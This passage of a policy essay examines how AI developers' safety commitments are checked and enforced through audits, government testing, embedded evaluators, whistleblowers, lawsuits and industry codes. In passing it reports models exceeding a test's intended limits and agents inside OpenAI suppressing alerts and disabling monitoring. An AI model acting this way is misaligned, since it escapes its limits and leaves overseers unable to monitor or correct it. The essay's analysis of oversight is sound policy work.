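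| Whistleblowers | What managers have hidden or failed to understand | Whatever their job gives them | Often the whistleblower, who may lose that job |

A government team that spends three weeks testing a model may find a dangerous ability without learning that the company's board never heard about it. An auditor who reads the board's minutes could notice this, but might not know how to test what the model can do.

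### Outside audits

An audit can be anything from a few days with a finished model to a search through the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four levels of assurance. At level one, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level two, they see more confidential material and assess the company as a whole. At level four, they could rule out serious deception by the company.

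In January 2026, the best existing work had reached only level one. The paper recommends that leading developers aim for level two in the near term and accepts that levels three and four are not yet feasible. An honest auditor working at level one could therefore approve a company that was deceiving it.

Audits also go out of date. If an auditor confirms in March that a test environment has no internet connection, and a contractor rebuilds the environment in April, the March finding is no longer reliable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions on which each finding depends, and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

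The most awkward problem is that developers usually choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can turn auditing into rubber-stamping, as they say happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. Suppose an auditor earns 2 units a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If reporting a serious fault would lose it the client, it would give up 10 units of income. If it overlooked the fault and the fault later came out, it would lose 50. But if the chance of that is only 0.1, the expected loss is 5, so a purely selfish auditor would keep quiet.

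An insurer could pay the auditor instead, or the money could come from a regulator's fund or an industry levy. The paper lists all three options but recommends none, because there is little evidence about how well they work. In the example, changing who pays would help only if someone other than the developer also chose the auditor, because an auditor picked by the developer would still lose 10 by annoying it.

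Qualified auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on advanced AI. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess developers, such as METR and Apollo Research. They therefore stand to benefit from more auditing, but they know from experience how little access developers tend to give.

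### Government testing before release

A government institute does not rely on the developer for income, and its staff may have security clearances that private testers lack, but it still needs the developer to give it access. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Britain's institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's launch that June and shared the results with the US institute.

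OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what such testing can find. In July 2025 a team from the American institute, by then renamed CAISI, worked on ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on its owner's behalf. The team found two previously unknown security flaws. At first it thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it later found that an attacker could get past those protections about half the time. OpenAI's earlier reports could not have disclosed these flaws, because nobody had found them yet. The case also suggests that testers need plenty of time, because a team that stopped at its first conclusion would have wrongly reported that the flaws were harmless.

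Outside testers can also find conduct that a developer has missed. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two testing partners had found incidents in which its models exceeded a test's intended limits. These tests sometimes use models with weakened safeguards, so the testing itself is dangerous and testers need secure systems of their own.

Brundage and colleagues say that governments seldom publish much about their assessments, though the British institute shares more than most. The British institute is much larger than its American counterpart, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

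Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about situations outside the test. Governments still have good reason to test models before release, but developers should keep monitoring their models afterwards, even if the results are good.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months and can follow a model through training. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in independent evaluators on these terms. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded on 12 September by promising to do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

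On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves in advance which staff it may interview |
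| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | One run; narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the models | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

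This is more access than most outsiders have had. Apollo's team of six can examine unreleased models, training data and the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, by comparison, had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

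But it isn't what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer who wants to report a manager is unlikely to do so. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

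Apollo negotiated some useful protections. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Other evaluators should ask for the same right to disclose refusals, since these give readers some idea of what to investigate next.

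None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi observes. This is the main omission for anyone judging a voluntary code. The projects could show that a model is deceptive or that a monitor is weak, but not whether OpenAI had shared vulnerabilities with its competitors or whether a manager had released a model against company policy.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator raises a different doubt, about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic picked the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will lead the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess.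 Accenture may do the work well, but reporting a damaging finding could put its other business with Anthropic at risk, as well as its evaluation fee. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, which would address this problem if Anthropic gave them equal access.

### People who already work there

Employees can see broken promises that outsiders can't detect by testing a finished model. OpenAI had pledged at least 20% of its computing resources to safety. Jan Leike, who had worked on safety there, said after leaving that the company had not kept this commitment. Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing OpenAI's models, because such tests don't measure how a company divides its computers between teams.

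In May 2024 OpenAI removed clauses that required employees to stay silent and let the company take back their stock options, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Altman said he wanted staff to feel comfortable raising concerns.

Staff may still hesitate to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. But Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. Such fear would weaken outside evaluation whatever the reason for the dismissals.

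California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such dangers. A salesperson who hears that the company has skipped a test may not be protected. A code could go further by having signatories promise not to punish any employee who speaks in good faith to an agreed evaluator or authority, and by naming who would hear complaints of retaliation.

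Whistleblowers can be wrong, because each sees only part of a large company and some have grievances. Investigators with proper access can best use whistleblowers' reports to decide which records to request.

### What others can do about a broken commitment

In the *pL* example, better checking raises *p*, the chance that others notice a broken commitment. The loss *L* depends on what they then do.

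| Response | Who can take it | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private correction | Auditors, government testers | The fault is honest and the developer wants to repair it | Nobody else learns about it |
| Publicity | Anyone with evidence | Customers, staff or investors care | The whole industry may share the blame |
| Loss of contracts | Governments, large customers | The buyer has a good alternative | A small buyer has little influence |
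| Expulsion from the code | The body that runs it | Membership is worth something | The expelled developer may stop reporting |
| Action for deceptive claims | Consumer authorities | The promise was public and specific | It is slow and depends on proving what the promise meant |
| Enforcement of a safety law | A regulator | A legal duty covers the same conduct | The regulator needs expert staff |

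Private correction should usually come first when a fault is dangerous and unrepaired, because publicity could help attackers. It needs a deadline, after which the tester tells someone else. Expulsion from a reporting scheme should come late, because it causes the developer some embarrassment but also frees it from having to report.

Purchasing contracts are a neglected way to enforce commitments. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make audits a condition of buying advanced AI, with the strictest requirements in fields such as defence and health. A developer would find it harder to ignore the loss of a defence ministry's business than a critical report. But the ministry would have to use a worse model for a while, and it may be unwilling to do so.

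On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) explains that the case relies on public nuisance and on a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

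State officials had said that the same attack fell below the reporting threshold in California's AI law. A general law about honest business may therefore cover conduct that a specialised law does not, because it applies without a definition of an AI incident.

The size of the penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each one. Bonta's office describes the attack as one of at least 80 incidents. If each incident counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each customer who had relied on a false promise, a hypothetical million customers would bring the total to $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, and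 either order could matter more than the fine.

Other states have so far done less. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a joint demand for openness about the incident. Making this demand takes the states very little effort and lets OpenAI know they are watching.

### The chemical industry's code

The best evidence on whether a voluntary code works without penalties comes from the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Its members cut pollution more slowly than the rest of the industry. In a 2000 study, King and Lenox tested the programme using figures that plants had to report to the government whether or not they belonged to it. They weighted each plant's toxic releases by how harmful the chemicals were, and estimated what a plant of that size and type would normally release. They then tracked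 how each plant compared with this estimate from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s.

Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison cannot prove that joining caused the slower improvement. But it is strong evidence against the hope that making a promise and meeting regularly to discuss it would lead members to improve faster.

In later work, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used data up to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a companion study, however, they found that membership cut accidents by roughly two-thirds.

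A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, voluntary AI codes should do better at protecting model weights, which developers badly want to keep, than at preventing harm to people outside the company. The evidence so far doesn't clearly support this. Weight security had the lowest scores in the White House study, though companies have good reasons not to disclose their security measures, which may have lowered those scores.

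From the mid-2000s the industry association required members to obtain certification from an outside auditor. The best-known studies use data that end before this change, so they cannot show whether certification reduced pollution. Auditors tend to examine management systems, but a plant with excellent procedures can still pollute more than its neighbours.

King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because both had to report pollution from the same chemicals to the same agency. AI has no equivalent compulsory figures, so a researcher could not use the same method to find out whether signing the Seoul commitments made developers safer. If the law required developers to publish even a few standard figures, such as the number of times a model had got past its controls, every voluntary code would be easier to judge.

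### Inspection by rivals, with a regulator behind it

American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, visit each plant roughly every two years and give it a confidential rating. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer can consider the ratings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission serves as a backstop because it can shut a reactor down.

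In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how this worked at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Managers took INPO's inspectors seriously only once the regulator had acted.

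Plants became much more reliable in the decades after INPO's creation. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because the regulator also became stricter and every operator was a member, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

Some of this arrangement would suit AI, because the industry has only a few leading developers, an accident at one would probably damage them all, and their own engineers know best what to look for. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports a small start in August 2025, when the two companies tested each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found concerning behaviour in two of OpenAI's models, especially around misuse, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were weaker on some jailbreak tests.

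But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic let the other inspect its offices, training runs or internal records. Nuclear operators could let each other into their control rooms because in INPO's early years most sold electricity in separate regions and so didn't compete for customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would learn things worth a lot of money, so independent specialists would have to do most of the inspecting, perhaps with engineers from rival companies helping to write the questions.

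Nuclear inspectors also work with a fairly settled technology. They can judge a valve or a shift rota against decades of experience, whereas AI evaluators still disagree about what makes a good test. No regulator in the United States can close an AI developer's unsafe project the way the nuclear regulator closed Peach Bottom.

### The EU code, a voluntary route to a legal duty

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to having such a regulator. It is hard to classify as voluntary or mandatory, because developers are free not to sign it but the AI Act still applies to them if they offer their models in the EU. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to assess and reduce serious risks from its most advanced models and show the Commission in some other way that it does so.

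The law's duties for these models began in August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

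A signatory that breaks the code does not automatically break the law. If a company promised an outside evaluation and then skipped it, the Commission could not fine it for the broken promise alone, but could ask how it had otherwise met its legal duty to assess the model. Signing gives a developer a fairly predictable way to comply with the law, and gives officials an agreed text to compare with the developer's conduct.

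Brundage and colleagues note that the code requires signatories to obtain independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. This leaves a gap, because so few assessors are available that a developer could truthfully claim to have found none. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing a list of qualified assessors who are available.

These powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to say how much difference they make. The maximum fine may matter less than whether the AI Office has enough technical staff to notice a breach. If a breach has a 1% chance of being detected, a €600 million fine has an expected cost of €6 million, which a developer might accept to launch a product a month earlier.

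### The White House accord

No law enforces the American accord of 29 September 2026. It asks companies that train and deploy advanced models to create four layers of control: measures that monitor models, an internal team that checks those measures, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports. President Trump called the accord morally binding, as Mascellino reports, and said AI companies should police themselves.

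The design is sensible, and the board committee could help prevent warnings from getting lost. The weakness is that the auditor checks whether controls "are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), and the company decides what is intended. If it designs a monitor to review 1% of its models' activity, and the monitor does review 1%, the auditor can report that the monitor is working as intended.

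The accord also does not define the qualifications an auditor needs, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but her reading of the text is fair.

The main progress since September has been to set dates. Besides the deadline for hiring an auditor, the signatories agreed on 3 December to form an internal team by the end of the year. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The companies also undertook to have minimum standards for their controls by that date.

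These dates make the accord much easier to check than it was in September. In January, outsiders can ask each company who its auditor is and whether the committee has met, but they cannot yet judge whether the controls are good enough, because the companies are still writing the minimum standards. OpenAI says its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, but a review of one training run is a poor substitute for an audit of whether its controls work across the company.

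The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Illinois has already started, with a law that requires audits of advanced AI developers from 2028. The law should show whether auditors become more demanding when a developer can no longer end the audits. That will depend on who chooses the auditors, since a developer that chooses its own can easily meet the requirement by hiring a lenient one.

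### Does legal backing make developers less candid?

Supporters of legal backing can point to Peach Bottom, where years of private criticism achieved little until a regulator acted. Responsible Care had no penalties in the years that King and Lenox studied, and its members lagged behind non-members. Both cases suggest that managers find it easier to ignore their peers than an authority that can cost them money, though neither case is an experiment.

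The opposing argument is that developers will say less once they can lose money over what they say. California's lawsuit lends this some support. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and Bonta cited this in his complaint. He would have had less to use against a company that kept the same discovery to itself. Other developers will have noticed, and their lawyers may well ask for vaguer reports.

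Companies can become even less candid once a legal dispute begins. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the allegation is true, a voluntary inquiry might have got no more out of the company, and it could not have asked a court to enforce its requests.

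Developers have not been especially open without legal pressure, which weakens the candour argument. OpenAI negotiated the limits on interviews and Slack access under a voluntary pledge, and its former silence clauses predate any American law that required it to report on its safety practices. Fear of the law can make a company guarded, but so can fear of competitors, journalists and customers, which a purely voluntary system does not remove.

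Legislators can write the duty as a broad principle, such as a duty to make advanced AI safe, or as specific rules about how to test it. Specific rules, like precise wording in a code, are easier to enforce but go out of date. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and adding rules as knowledge improves. A voluntary code fits this approach well because it can describe good practice in detail while the law supplies the duty. The approach assumes that regulators can judge a developer's practices even if they could not have designed them, which again requires expert staff.

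Legislators can also influence whether developers report their own faults through the penalties they set. Suppose a developer must pay 15 for a fault it reports and 60 for a hidden fault that others discover. If the chance of discovery is *p*, hiding the fault costs 60*p* on average, so a purely selfish developer reports it only if *p* exceeds 0.25. If *p* is 0.1, hiding the fault costs only 6 on average, so the developer hides it.

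Cutting the penalty for reported faults to 5 would make reporting cheaper than concealment, but it would also give developers less reason to avoid faults. Raising the penalty for concealment above 150 would work too, if courts were willing to impose it. Better checking avoids both difficulties. If evaluators and protected employees raised *p* to 0.3, reporting would be cheaper even with the original penalties. A legislature that wants developers to report faults should therefore put at least as much effort into access for evaluators and protection for employees as into the size of the fines.
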